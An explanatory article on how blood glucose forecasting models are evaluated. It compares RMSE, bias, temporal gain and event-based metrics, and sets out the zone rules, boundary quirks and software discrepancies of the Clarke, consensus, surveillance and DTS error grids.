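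Jeffries and colleagues broke down the RMSE of their eight models in the same way. Errors were larger at low and high glucose than in between. At horizons up to 30 minutes, linear extrapolation, which is not trained on data, was the most accurate model in the lowest range, ahead of GluForecast. Over all readings at 30 minutes, however, it had the highest RMSE of the eight, 30.6 mg/dL against GluForecast's 20.0. More complex models did better at longer horizons. Jeffries and colleagues take linear extrapolation's advantage at low glucose as a sign that models trained on data may not generalize well to that range.

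However, the result does not show that linear extrapolation would make a better alarm. For the person whose glucose fell from 105 to 90 mg/dL in 15 minutes, extrapolation forecasts 60 mg/dL at 12:30, and the model trained on MSE forecasts 95. In the 30% of cases that end at 60, extrapolation is right and the trained model is 35 too high. In the other 70%, extrapolation is 50 too low and the trained model is 15 too low. Over all cases, the RMSE is 41.8 mg/dL for extrapolation and 22.9 for the trained model.

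Jeffries and colleagues group the errors by the later reading, so only the cases that ended at 60 mg/dL would count toward the lowest range, and extrapolation would have an RMSE of 0 there. Its false warnings would count toward the normal range. A program that always forecast 60 mg/dL would also do very well in the lowest range. The breakdown therefore shows how far off the models were when a low occurred, but not how often they forecast a low that didn't occur.

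### The direction and place of an error

RMSE does not show whether a model tends to forecast too high or too low. The bias, which is the average of ŷ − y, does show this because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The MSE equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, so a small bias adds little to the total. If a model has no bias and an RMSE of 19.4 mg/dL, adding 5 mg/dL to every forecast raises the RMSE to only 20.0. That 5 mg/dL can determine whether an alarm sounds when someone's glucose is heading for 68 mg/dL.

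The LSTM in MetaboNet-Bench came second at 30 minutes, with an RMSE only 0.11 mg/dL higher than GluForecast's. But Jeffries and colleagues found that it consistently forecast glucose too high at every horizon, a bias that delays warnings of lows. The errors of the models in general centered around zero.

RMSE also gives an error of a given size the same weight wherever it falls on the glucose scale. Wolff, Royston and colleagues make this criticism of both RMSE and MAE in *GluPredKit*, a paper on software for comparing forecasting models. They add that the field has no established standard for how accurate a forecast must be to be clinically safe.

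The MARD gives errors more weight as glucose falls. An error of 20 mg/dL counts twice as much at a reading of 60 as at 120, but the weight rises gradually, with no jump at 70 or 54, where treatment changes. Some researchers therefore multiply each error by a penalty that depends on both the forecast and the reading. *Personalized blood glucose prediction*, a study of 100 virtual patients, does this in its modified RMSE and MARD. Other researchers use such penalties in training.

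The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. At 60 minutes in MetaboNet-Bench, GluForecast had the lowest RMSE (33.2 mg/dL against 33.4 for the LSTM), but the LSTM had the lowest MARD (18.6% against 18.9%).

### Forecasts that trail the real curve

A forecast can have a respectable RMSE and still come too late to be useful. Persistence is an extreme case, because its 30-minute forecasts trace the real glucose curve half an hour late and so never give advance warning of a change. Yet in Wolff and colleagues' benchmark on MetaboNet, its RMSE was 25 mg/dL, only 2 mg/dL above that of the best models.

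Temporal gain measures this lateness:

temporal gain = prediction horizon − delay

Researchers find the delay by sliding the forecast curve back in time until its correlation with the real curve is highest. Wolff and colleagues try shifts from 0 to 30 minutes in five-minute steps, so a 30-minute forecast can have a gain between 0 and 30 minutes. Persistence has a delay of 30 minutes and a gain of 0.

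At a 30-minute prediction horizon, a model with a gain of 10 minutes trails the real curve by 20 minutes. If glucose drops below 70 mg/dL at 12:20, the forecast curve does so at 12:40. The model issued that forecast at 12:10, so the warning comes 10 minutes before the low, which may be too late to prevent it with sugar.

A model could have a perfect temporal gain and still be dangerous, because adding 40 mg/dL to every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged. The method also finds a single delay for the whole recording, and large swings, such as those after meals, affect the correlation most. The gain may therefore be a poor measure of how early a model predicts a slow fall at night.

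### A composite of three measures

In *Blood Glucose Prediction Algorithms Require Clinically Relevant Performance Criteria Beyond Accuracy*, Wolff, Schaathun and colleagues (2025) argue that RMSE favors models that keep predicting values in the target range, because most readings lie there. Such models can score well while missing lows, highs and rapid changes. As an alternative, they propose a composite glucose prediction metric that combines RMSE, temporal gain and the geometric mean, a measure of event prediction.

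The geometric mean sorts readings and forecasts into three ranges: below 70 mg/dL, 70 to 180, and above 180. The recall for a range is the share of readings in it that the model also forecast to be in it. The three recalls are then combined:

geometric mean = ∛(recall for lows × recall in range × recall for highs)

Suppose a model's recall is 40% for lows, 95% for in-range readings and 85% for highs. If 4% of readings are low and 26% are high, about 90% of its forecasts fall in the right category, but the geometric mean of its three recalls is only 0.69. A model that never forecasts a low has a geometric mean of 0, however accurate its other forecasts are.

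Wolff and colleagues computed the composite for five methods on OhioT1DM:

- persistence
- a naive linear regression
- ridge regression
- ridge regression trained with a custom loss that emphasizes rare but clinically critical values
- a physiology-based model

The data-driven model with the lowest RMSE predicted glycemic events poorly. Ridge regression with the custom loss predicted them better, which suggests that the poor predictions are partly due to what the models are trained to minimize. But the dataset covers only 12 people, and Wolff and colleagues say that the criteria need further clinical validation. Any composite measure depends on a judgment about how many mg/dL of RMSE a minute of extra warning is worth.

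The 2026 MetaboNet benchmark kept the three measures separate. It tested seven simple models at a 30-minute horizon on about 10.7 million samples.

| Model | RMSE (mg/dL) | Temporal gain (minutes) | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 25 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Linear extrapolation | 32 | 15 | 0.83 |
| Autoregressive (weighted sum of the last three readings) | 23 | 10 | 0.72 |
| Physiological model adapted from Loop | 26 | 10 | 0.82 |
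| Single-layer neural network | 24 | 5 | 0.73 |
| Linear support vector regression | 23 | 10 | 0.77 |
| Two-layer neural network | 24 | 5 | 0.72 |

The autoregressive model shares the lowest RMSE but is hardly better than persistence at predicting events. Linear extrapolation has the highest RMSE but is best on the other two measures. The model adapted from Loop comes close to linear extrapolation in event prediction with a much lower RMSE, but the researchers set its parameters from each person's insulin use over the whole recording, including the part it had to forecast, and this may have inflated its results.

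The 2025 study also used Pareto analysis, which compares models without combining the measures into one number. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. By the rounded figures in the table, only linear extrapolation, the physiological model and support vector regression are on the frontier. Both neural networks are worse than support vector regression on all three measures, but they are tiny and went through the training data only once, so their scores are weak evidence about deep learning in general.

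The geometric mean also has a flaw, because false alarms barely lower it. Suppose 1,000 readings include 40 lows and 700 readings in range. A model forecasts 32 of the lows but also forecasts lows for 70 of the readings in range. Its recall is 80% for lows and 90% in range, although more than two-thirds of its low forecasts are false. Precision, the share of predicted events that really happen, would reflect these false alarms. *Glycemic-Aware and Architecture-Agnostic Training Framework for Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2025) uses precision alongside recall. Without precision, linear extrapolation's score of 0.83 doesn't show how many false alarms a user would get.

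In a small trial, a user's judgment of live glucose forecasts did not match these metrics. Wolff, Steinert and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Blood Glucose Prediction Reveals a Discrepancy*, first computed the RMSE of a ridge regression and an LSTM on a benchmark dataset to check that their models were consistent with published work. They then ran both models in a smartphone app with one participant's data and used a questionnaire to evaluate the forecasts. The researchers suspect that the metrics fail to reflect critical situations, though one participant is very little evidence.

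### What RMSE is still good for

RMSE is a proper score for the average outcome, so a model gets the best expected score only by forecasting the true expected value and cannot improve its score by exaggerating. The geometric mean lacks this property. For the person at 90 mg/dL and falling, forecasting 60 raises recall for lows, even though 95 is the better estimate of the average outcome.

RMSE can be compared between models if they forecast the same readings at the same horizon. Comparisons across datasets are much less reliable. According to Jeffries and colleagues, Gluformer had an RMSE of 15.4 mg/dL for one-hour forecasts on one dataset. On MetaboNet-Bench, which uses different data, the same design had an RMSE of 36.4 mg/dL at the sixtieth minute, or 24.3 mg/dL over all twelve steps of the hour. All the trained models in the benchmark were within about 3.3 mg/dL of one another at the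 sixtieth minute, so a change of data can affect RMSE more than the choice of model.

Even on the same data, the average can hide differences between people. All the models in MetaboNet-Bench were markedly less accurate for people under 20, so a parent cannot assume that the overall RMSE applies to a child.

With millions of forecasts, researchers can use RMSE to detect very small differences in average accuracy. At 30 minutes, the 95% confidence interval for RMSE was 19.91 to 20.00 mg/dL for GluForecast and 20.01 to 20.11 mg/dL for the LSTM. The difference is probably real, but it is far smaller than the error of the sensors, and it does not show whether software that doses insulin would work better with one model than the other.

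## How the Clarke error grid sorts errors into zones A to E

Home blood glucose meters came into use in the early 1980s, and researchers often described their accuracy with statistics such as correlation coefficients. A meter's readings can correlate closely with laboratory values over the whole range and still be unreliable at low glucose, where errors do the most harm. In *Evaluating clinical accuracy of systems for self-monitoring of blood glucose* (1987), William Clarke and four colleagues proposed judging a meter by what a patient would do after seeing its readings. Their method considers the meter's value, the reference value, the relative difference between them, and what that difference means for treatment.

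Clarke and colleagues called their method error grid analysis (EGA). A researcher plots each meter reading against the reference value on the Clarke error grid, a chart with five zones, A to E, and reports the share of points in each zone. Forecasting papers that report "EGA" results and those that report "Clarke error grid" results have almost always used the same chart.

Clarke and his colleagues tried the method on five meters that measured light reflected from a test strip, on a strip that users read by eye, and on glucose measured in blood spots on filter paper. They also reanalyzed three earlier comparisons of meters. In all the results they presented, at least 94% of the readings fell in zones A and B, so at most 6% fell in the three zones of dangerous errors.

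When researchers apply the grid to forecasts, they plot the later CGM reading on the horizontal axis and the forecast on the vertical axis. Perfect forecasts lie on the diagonal, and forecasts that are too high lie above it.

### The rules for each zone

The grid is based on a simple model of treatment in which the patient tries to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the same limits that define time in range today. The patient acts to raise glucose when it is below 70 and to lower it when it is above 180, and otherwise does nothing. A value within 20% of the reference counts as accurate enough.

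*ClarkeErrorGrid.py* (Tsue, 2017), a free program that draws the grid, sorts points into zones with a series of tests. The table below gives these tests as rules, where y is the later reading and ŷ is the forecast, both in mg/dL. The rules overlap, so a point belongs to the first zone in the table whose rule it meets.

| Zone | Rule | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8y ≤ ŷ ≤ 1.2y, or both y and ŷ ≤ 70 | correct |
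| E | y ≤ 70 and ŷ ≥ 180, or y ≥ 180 and ŷ ≤ 70 | the opposite of what is needed |
| C | 70 ≤ y ≤ 290 and ŷ ≥ y + 110, or 130 ≤ y ≤ 180 and ŷ ≤ 1.4y − 182 | too strong (overcorrection) |
| D | y ≤ 70 or y ≥ 240, while 70 ≤ ŷ ≤ 180 | missing (failure to detect) |
| B | all other points | none, or harmless |

The error allowed in zone A grows with glucose. A forecast may be off by 20 mg/dL at a reading of 100 and by 60 at a reading of 300. When the reading is low, any forecast of 70 or less counts as accurate, because the person would take sugar whether acting on the forecast or the reading.

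A point in zone E means that someone with low glucose would take insulin, or that someone with high glucose would eat sugar. Zone D contains errors that would leave low or high glucose untreated. On the low side it starts at 70, the bottom of the target range, but on the high side it starts at 240, although the target range ends at 180. A forecast of 150 when the reading is 200 therefore falls in zone B, even though it missed a high. This leniency is consistent with the slow harm that moderately high glucose does.

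The upper boundary of zone C, 110 mg/dL above the reading, follows from the treatment picture if the patient corrects only to the top of the target range. Someone who sees a value ŷ above 180 then takes enough insulin to lower glucose by ŷ − 180. The real glucose ends at

y − (ŷ − 180)

which is below 70 exactly when ŷ is more than y + 110. Someone who corrects to a lower target T ends below 70 as soon as ŷ is more than y + (T − 70). With a target of 120, the limit is 50 mg/dL above the reading instead of 110.

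The lower part of zone C covers people with normal glucose who would eat because of a falsely low forecast. Someone who eats enough to raise the forecast value ŷ to 70 mg/dL would push their actual glucose y above 180 when ŷ is less than y − 110. The actual boundary is more lenient. When y is 150, this reasoning would put forecasts below 40 in zone C, but only forecasts of 28 or less fall there.

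Zone B contains every forecast that the other zones don't cover, so its errors are of quite different kinds. A forecast of 150 at a reading of 110 would not change treatment for a patient who treats only outside the target range. A forecast of 50 at a reading of 120 also falls in zone B, although it is a false warning of a severe low. At readings below 130, every false warning of a low falls in zone A or B, however extreme the forecast.

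### Worked pairs

| Later reading | Forecast | Error | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 240 | +40 | A |
| 60 | 20 | −40 | A |
| 60 | 100 | +40 | D |
| 65 | 77 | +12 | A |
| 60 | 75 | +15 | D |
| 52 | 72 | +20 | D |
| 52 | 115 | +63 | D |
| 100 | 200 | +100 | B |

The first three pairs are the 40 mg/dL errors from the opening section, which all have the same squared error. The grid's main advantage over RMSE is that it separates the forecast of 100 mg/dL, which would have hidden a low, from the other two.

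The next two pairs show how rough that separation is. One person's glucose is heading for 65 mg/dL with a forecast of 77, and another's is heading for 60 with a forecast of 75. With an alarm set at 70, neither gets a warning, and both need sugar. But the first forecast counts as "clinically accurate" (zone A) because it is within 20% of the true value, a limit of 78. The second counts as a dangerous failure to detect (zone D) because it is above the 20% limit of 72.

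A missed low can count as accurate only in a small triangle of the chart, where the reading is between 58.3 and 70 and the forecast is between 70 and 84. When the reading is below 58.3, any forecast within 20% of it is also below 70 and would set off the alarm. Every missed reading below 54, the threshold for level 2 hypoglycemia, therefore falls in zone D or E, as the grid's designers intended for the most dangerous lows.

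All errors in zone D count the same, however large they are. In the earlier example of ten forecasts, Model 2's forecast of 115 for a reading of 52 falls in D, and so does the 72 that Model 1 might have given. Since the other nine forecasts of each model fall in A, both models would have 90% in A and 10% in D. Zone D also includes a forecast of 83 for a reading of 69, which is an error of 14 mg/dL at the very edge of the target range, and a forecast of 179 for a reading of 40.

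The forecast of 200 mg/dL at a reading of 100 falls in B because it is 10 mg/dL short of the boundary with C. Whether that label is right depends on the glucose level the patient corrects to, which the chart does not state. For a patient who corrects to 180, the label is right, because the insulin lowers glucose by 20, to 80 mg/dL. If the patient instead aims for 120, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the forecast calls for 1.6 units. That dose lowers glucose by 80, from 100 to 20 mg/dL, which can kill. Patients may notice symptoms and eat in time, but this error is not benign.

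Automated insulin delivery departs further from the grid's assumptions about treatment, because the software also adjusts insulin while glucose is between 70 and 180. A forecast of 170 at a reading of 110 falls in zone B on the assumption that nobody treats a value of 170, but a pump may well deliver more insulin in response.

### Jumps at the boundaries

Risk changes gradually with the size of an error, but the zones have sharp boundaries, and some very different zones border each other. At a reading of 181 mg/dL, a forecast of 71 falls in zone B, which is considered benign, while a forecast of 70 falls in zone E, the most dangerous. The rule has some logic, since the person might treat a value of 70 with sugar and leave 71 alone, but a difference of 1 mg/dL is too small to justify such different ratings.

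The corner where a reading of 70 meets a forecast of 180 is stranger still:

- reading 69, forecast 179: zone D
- reading 69, forecast 180: zone E
- reading 71, forecast 180: zone B
- reading 71, forecast 182: zone C

These four points lie within 3 mg/dL of one another, and they cover every zone except A. Sensor error is larger than 3 mg/dL. A sensor that is off by 8% on average is typically wrong by 5 or 6 mg/dL at a glucose of 70, so chance partly determines the zone of a forecast near this corner. A forecast of 70 falls in B if the sensor later shows 179 and in E if it shows 181.

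Few forecasts land near this corner, because an error of 110 mg/dL is rare at short horizons. The boundary between A and D matters more in practice, because many forecasts that narrowly miss a mild low fall close to it. For readings below 70 mg/dL, A borders D directly, with no B between them. At a reading of 65, a forecast of 78 counts as accurate and a forecast of 79 counts as a failure to detect the low.

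### Programs that disagree

Researchers usually count the zones with software that someone else wrote, and the programs do not always agree. *Clarke and Parkes (Consensus) error grid analysis*, a package for the statistics language R, and methcomp, a Python package, follow the same general scheme as Tsue's program. They differ in whether a value of exactly 70 counts as low, and in which zone wins where two rules overlap. An older version of the R package also had a narrower zone A. Applying each program's rules to six points gives these results:

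| Reading, forecast | Tsue | R package | R package, older version | methcomp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 70 | A | D | B | D |
| 65, 50 | A | A | B | A |
| 70, 140 | D | B | B | B |
| 170, 50 | B | C | C | C |
| 180, 60 | E | E | C | C |
| 300, 70 | E | E | E | D |

Most of these disagreements concern points that lie exactly on a line between zones. A neural network's forecasts have decimals and are seldom exactly 70, but CGM readings are whole numbers, so some are. When the reading is 70 and the forecast is 140, Tsue's program counts a missed low, while the other three count a benign error. A recording has few such points, but it also has few lows, so these points can noticeably change the share of lows counted as missed.

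The result for a reading of 170 and a forecast of 50 comes from a bug. Tsue wrote the file for Python 2, in which dividing the whole number 7 by 5 gives 1 instead of 1.4. The rule for the lower part of zone C then requires a forecast below zero, so all the points that belong there end up in B. Converting the file to Python 3 corrects the boundary without any change to the formula. With the original file, a model's share of points in zones A and B comes out slightly too high.

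Tsue had based the program on MATLAB code by Edgar Guevara Codina, which had also been corrected. According to the change log in Guevara Codina's *Clarke Error Grid Analysis* (2013), version 1.1 corrected the upper boundary between zones B and C, and version 1.2 fixed display errors. Employees of two medical device companies had pointed out the mistakes.

Some forecasting papers state the rules differently. Liu, Vehí and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Glucose Forecasting Using a Physiological Model and Deconvolution*, tested forecasts up to two hours ahead on ten adults with type 1 diabetes. They describe zone A in the usual way, but their zone C contains forecasts more than 100 mg/dL *below* the reading, and forecasts of 70 or less when the reading is between 130 and 180. On the high side, their zone D starts at a reading of 180 instead of 240.

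If these definitions were applied literally, many points would change zones. A forecast of 150 at a reading of 200 would be in D instead of B, and a forecast of 60 at a reading of 150 would be in C instead of B. A forecast of 215 at a reading of 100, which is an overcorrection error on the usual grid, would meet none of the conditions for C. This looks like a slip in the description, since it would leave out of C the errors that lead to too much insulin, and Liu and colleagues may well have counted the zones with standard code. But a reader who compares their zone percentages with another paper's cannot be sure that the letters mean the same thing, so the share in zone A is safer to compare than the shares in the other zones.

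### Early criticism

Ten years after the grid appeared in *Diabetes Care*, David Gough and Elliot Botvinick published reservations in the same journal about using it to validate glucose assays. The lasting objections concern the grid's assumptions about patients, its lack of a standard for passing, and its treatment of each point in isolation.

The Clarke grid assumes that every patient has the same target range. Some intensive-care trials aimed to keep glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL, and for a patient with that goal, a value of 160 would call for treatment. If the true glucose were 100, the Clarke grid would put that value in zone B. In *The Progress of Glucose Monitoring*, a review of sensing technology, Villena Gonzales, Mobashsher and Abbosh (2019) object that the Clarke grid and the later consensus grid cannot identify situations that require tight control. They add that both grids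 are falling out of use as regulators tighten their requirements and clinicians become more aware of the harm that wrong readings do. This may be true of device testing, but forecasting researchers still use the Clarke grid.

The grid also had no agreed pass mark. Manufacturers included its results in FDA applications for more than two decades, but at a public meeting on glucose meters in March 2010, participants were still asking the agency to decide what percentage of points should fall in each zone.

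The original grid judges each glucose value in isolation. This suited fingerstick meters, which give single values, but a continuous sensor or a forecasting model produces a curve, and patients act on the direction of change as well as the glucose level. In *Evaluating Clinical Accuracy of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems* (2008), Clarke, Stacey Anderson and Boris Kovatchev described the grid's inadequacies for continuous sensors and presented an extension that also checks the rate and direction of change.

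The original grid can place every forecast in zone A even when the forecasts get the trend wrong. For example, a person's sensor reads 100, then 90, then 80 mg/dL over half an hour, and a model forecasts 85, 90 and 95 for the same moments. Each forecast is within 20% of its reading, so all three fall in zone A, but the person's glucose is falling toward a low while the forecasts are rising.

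## The later grids: consensus, surveillance, DTS and rate of change

Clarke and his colleagues based their zones on their own model of how patients treat diabetes. Most designers of later grids asked groups of clinicians how dangerous an error would be, and some also accounted for the direction and speed of glucose changes.

### The consensus grid

In 2000 Joan Parkes and three colleagues published the consensus grid, also called the Parkes grid. They surveyed 100 endocrinologists, according to *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo*. The clinicians judged how much risk a patient would run by acting on a wrong meter value, and Parkes and colleagues turned the answers into five zones:

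- A: no effect on what the patient does
- B: a different action, with little or no effect on the outcome
- C: a different action that is likely to affect the outcome
- D: a different action that could carry significant medical risk
- E: a different action that could have dangerous consequences

Clarke's zone C stands for overcorrecting, zone D for missing a low or high, and zone E for treating in the wrong direction. The consensus grid's zones instead rank errors by how much harm they could do. This grid has separate versions for type 1 and type 2 diabetes because, as Villena Gonzales and colleagues explain, people with type 2 tolerate larger errors.

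The consensus grid also has a pass mark, which the Clarke grid lacked. The international standard for home meters, ISO 15197:2013, requires at least 99% of a meter's values to fall in zones A and B of the type 1 version.

Each boundary consists of straight segments between corner points, which Pfützner and colleagues published in 2013. On the type 1 grid, the upper edge of zone A rises from a forecast of 50 at a reading of 30 to a forecast of 170 at a reading of 140. At a reading of 60 it therefore lies at

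50 + (60 − 30) × 120/110 = 82.7 mg/dL

The same arithmetic gives the zones of the pairs from the Clarke section, plus a missed high:

| Later reading | Forecast | Clarke | Consensus, type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | A | B |
| 60 | 75 | D | A |
| 52 | 72 | D | A |
| 60 | 100 | D | C |
| 52 | 115 | D | C |
| 100 | 200 | B | C |
| 300 | 150 | D | B |

From the Clarke grid to the consensus grid, the forecast of 200 at a reading of 100, which could lead to a fatal dose, moves out of the benign zone. The missed high at 300 moves into it, which is consistent with high glucose doing harm slowly. In one corner of the Clarke grid, four points within 3 mg/dL of one another fall in four different zones. The consensus grid puts all four in zone C.

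Near the low threshold, though, the consensus grid is more lenient than the Clarke grid. A forecast of 72 mg/dL at a reading of 52 misses a low, yet it falls in the zone for errors that don't affect clinical action. On the Clarke grid, a missed low can count as accurate only when the reading is above 58.3, but on the consensus grid this can happen at any reading from about 48 to 70, with forecasts as high as 93. Parkes and colleagues collected the clinicians' answers in 1994, 25 years before the 2019 consensus set today's goals for time below 70 and 54.

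### The surveillance grid

According to David Klonoff, the endocrinologist who heads the Diabetes Technology Society, the surveillance grid originated because the FDA wanted a way to judge how dangerous an inaccurate meter was when a manufacturer recalled it (Healio, *New error grid better tailored to assess CGM accuracy*, 2025). Klonoff and his colleagues presented the grid in *The surveillance error grid* (2014).

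*Computing the Surveillance Error Grid Analysis* (Kovatchev, Wakeman, Breton and colleagues, 2014) describes how the surveillance error grid works. The grid's designers wrote four patient scenarios, two with type 1 diabetes and two with type 2, and 206 clinicians each rated two of them, giving 412 responses. Each clinician first divided the glucose scale into ranges that call for five actions: emergency treatment for low glucose, sugar by mouth, no action, insulin (or exercise and less food), and emergency treatment for high glucose. The clinician then rated the risk, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme), of taking the action the meter value called for when the true value called for a different one.

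Suppose a clinician recommends eating sugar when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. If the meter shows 75 and the true value is 60, the patient doesn't eat the sugar they need, and the clinician rates how risky that is. The designers averaged the ratings from all 412 responses for every pair of whole-number meter and true values from 20 to 600 mg/dL, which gives 581 × 581 = 337,561 risk scores.

Because each pair's score is an average, risk changes almost continuously across the chart, without the Clarke grid's sharp jumps. Each clinician's own ratings did jump from one zone to the next, but the average is smooth because the clinicians put their boundaries in different places. If 70% of them rate an error 0 and 30% rate it 2, its score is 0.6, which counts as a slight risk even though no clinician rated it slight. The score therefore mixes the danger of an error with clinicians' disagreement about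 it.

The survey also weakened the case for separate type 1 and type 2 grids. The clinicians' action boundaries were consistent across the scenarios, whether or not the patient used insulin, and pediatric and adult clinicians gave similar answers. The designers therefore combined all the responses into one grid.

Software sorts the surveillance grid's scores into eight zones, most of them half a point wide. It counts errors above and below the diagonal separately, since values that are too high create a risk of low glucose and values that are too low create a risk of high glucose. To find a cutoff, Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a meter that just met the international standard, and 3.2% of its values scored above 0.5, outside the "no risk" zone. They suggested classing any meter with 3.2% or more of its values outside that zone as insufficiently accurate, but noted that the percentages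 depend on how a device's errors are distributed.

A risk score for every pair makes it possible to rate a forecasting model with a single number. *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks* uses the average

SE = (1/T) Σ e(yₜ, ŷₜ)

where e is the surveillance score for the reading yₜ and the forecast ŷₜ, and T is the number of forecasts. Unlike squared error, e depends on where on the glucose scale the miss occurs. As with squared error, though, averaging dilutes rare misses. If a model misses one half-hour low at a risk of 3 and its other forecasts that day score 0, the average is 0.06, far inside the "no risk" range.

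### The DTS grid

Ten years later the Diabetes Technology Society (DTS) convened 89 experts (94, according to Healio) to revise the surveillance grid. *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix* (2024) reports that they smoothed its zone borders into straight lines and returned to five zones, A to E, for no, mild, moderate, high and extreme risk. The zones are the same for fingerstick meters and continuous sensors. Klonoff told Healio that until then experts had not agreed on any grid for continuous sensors.

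The change of borders had little effect on results for meters. In combined data from 18 meters, 2.6% of the pairs moved from zone A to zone B and 2.6% moved the other way. But meter readings are mostly close to the true value, so these data barely test the borders between the higher-risk zones, where forecasts an hour ahead fall more often than meter readings do.

The experts also compared the share in zone A with the MARD in 22 studies of meters and nine of continuous sensors. A share of 90% corresponded to a MARD of about 10%, and each extra percentage point in zone A to a MARD about 0.33 points lower:

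MARD ≈ 10 − 0.33 × (share in A − 90)

The DTS border between zones A and B is very similar to the consensus grid's, according to Bond, Asma and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia*. The forecast of 75 at a reading of 60, a dangerous failure to detect on the Clarke grid, therefore very probably counts as no risk on the DTS grid. The forecast of 72 at a reading of 52 is only 2 mg/dL inside the consensus border and could fall on either side of the DTS one. The forecasts of 100 at a reading of 60 and 200 at a reading of 100 are well outside zone A on both grids. Switching from the Clarke grid to the DTS grid can therefore improve a model's score near the low threshold with the same forecasts.

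### Direction and speed

The forecasts described earlier, which rose from 85 to 95 while glucose fell from 100 to 80, are in zone A on all of these grids. In 2004, Boris Kovatchev and three colleagues had published continuous glucose error grid analysis, a method that checks the trend as well as the value. It uses a point grid like Clarke's and a rate grid, which compares how fast the reference and sensor readings changed over the last 15 minutes, in mg/dL per minute.

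Zone A of the rate grid contains sensor rates within 1 mg/dL per minute of the reference rate, with wider limits when glucose changes fast. Zone E contains pairs in which the sensor and reference readings change quickly in opposite directions. A table then uses each pair's zones on the point and rate grids to classify it as an accurate reading, a benign error or a clinically significant error, with separate rules for low, normal and high glucose.

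In the example, the readings fall by 0.67 mg/dL per minute and the forecasts rise by 0.33. The rates differ by exactly 1 mg/dL per minute, so the pair lies on the edge of zone A even on the rate grid. A flat forecast is likewise in zone A whenever glucose changes by less than 1 mg/dL per minute, so high scores on this grid are easy to get when glucose is steady. In *Point and trend accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring using intravenous microdialysis*, which tested a sensor on seven critically ill patients, 96% of the pairs fell in zone A of the rate grid and 3.7% in zone B.

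Kovatchev and colleagues also widened the zones of the point grid when glucose changes fast, to allow for the lag between blood and the fluid around the sensor. If glucose falls by more than 2 mg/dL per minute, the upper limit of zone A rises by 20 mg/dL. This makes sense for a sensor checked against blood, but a forecast is checked against a later reading from the same kind of sensor, so there is no such lag to allow for. If that later reading is 65 mg/dL during a fast fall, a forecast of 98 mg/dL would still be in zone A of the point grid, although Clarke's upper limit is 78 mg/dL. The rate grid may detect the error, but only if the forecast also gets the speed of the fall wrong.

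In 2011 Sivananthan and colleagues adapted the method to forecasts as the prediction error grid (PRED-EGA). They pointed out that the original calculates the rate of change from past readings, while a forecast concerns future values. Suppose a model at noon predicts 120 mg/dL for 12:30, the person starts lunch at 12:05, and at 12:15 the model predicts 180 for 12:45. Comparing the two forecasts gives a rise of 4 mg/dL per minute, which the model never predicted, since most of the difference comes from information that arrived after noon.

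PRED-EGA instead estimates the rate from the predicted glucose curve. Sivananthan and colleagues tested it on ten virtual and ten real patients. When they applied the original method directly to 20-minute forecasts, up to 70% of the forecasts it labeled erroneous at high glucose were accurate, and at low glucose it missed real errors. PRED-EGA corrects the rate calculation but keeps the original risk categories.

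The DTS experts' trend accuracy matrix compares the trend a sensor shows with the trend in the reference values and assigns one of five risk levels. Healio describes a slight underestimate of the rate of change as a mild risk and a slight overestimate as a moderate one. A large underestimate of a rise is a high risk, and a large overestimate is an extreme risk because it can prompt insulin that the person doesn't need. In a test on pooled sensor data, 73% of the trends matched the reference, and none fell in the most extreme categories.

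This asymmetry is useful for forecasts too. For the person whose glucose was 90 mg/dL at noon, the forecast of 95 for 12:30 implied a rise of about 0.2 mg/dL per minute, but glucose fell by 1 mg/dL per minute to 60. The matrix treats errors in this direction as more dangerous. However, it covers the trend a sensor shows now, so using it for a forecast would require a rule for turning a predicted curve into a single trend.

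### What forecasting papers use

Most forecasting papers still use the Clarke grid, including *Glycemic-Aware and Architecture-Agnostic Training Framework for Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2025). Rate-based methods have had some use, for example in the GLYFE benchmark, which scored its models with continuous glucose error grid analysis. The DTS grid has not yet replaced the others, even among sensor researchers. In April 2026, Torimoto and Okada listed the main grids for continuous sensors as Clarke, consensus, surveillance and continuous glucose error grid analysis, leaving out DTS.

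Forecasting researchers have started to adopt the DTS grid. Jeffries and colleagues report the share of 30-minute forecasts in each zone for every model in MetaboNet-Bench, and GluForecast did best. Tan and McBeth (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, chose the grid as the intended replacement for the Clarke grid. They tested models that estimate their own uncertainty, using data from 25 people with type 1 diabetes, but report only the share of forecasts in zone A, which was between 95.5 and 96.8% at 30 minutes.

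Reporting only zone A avoids having to judge whether zone B is benign, but it doesn't show whether the other 3 to 4% of forecasts carry mild or extreme risk. At one forecast every five minutes, 3 to 4% is about ten forecasts a day, enough to cover most of the time that someone who meets the consensus goals spends below 70 mg/dL.

Tan and McBeth did use all five zones, numbered 1 to 5, to check whether a model's uncertainty was higher for forecasts in riskier zones. For their best model, uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the size of the error but only 0.21 with the risk zone. Part of the gap is probably an artifact of the ranking, because nearly all the forecasts are in zone A and so have the same rank.

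### Do judgments about meters apply to forecasts?

All these uses assume that clinicians' judgments about meter errors also hold for forecast errors. Clinicians in the surveillance survey judged what would happen if a patient acted on a measured value instead of the true value at the same moment. A patient who sees a forecast also sees the current reading, and the danger of a wrong forecast depends on both.

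The Clarke, consensus, surveillance and DTS grids do not account for the sensor reading at the time a forecast is made. Suppose a forecast made at noon for 12:30 is 115 mg/dL and the later reading is 52. If the sensor showed 58 at noon, the person probably took sugar whatever the forecast, and the error did little harm. If the sensor showed 95, the forecast may have led the person to do nothing. All four grids plot these two cases at the same point.

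Readings and forecasts also call for different actions. One of the five actions in the survey was emergency treatment for low glucose, which is appropriate for a reading of 40 but not for a forecast of 40 half an hour ahead. And at the time of the 1994 survey, people with diabetes measured their glucose a few times a day, so a wrong value could stand for hours. A forecasting model can replace a wrong forecast five minutes later, so a single missed low is less dangerous in an alarm than on a meter, as long as the next forecasts are better. But the correction comes too late for someone who has already taken a bolus based on the first forecast.

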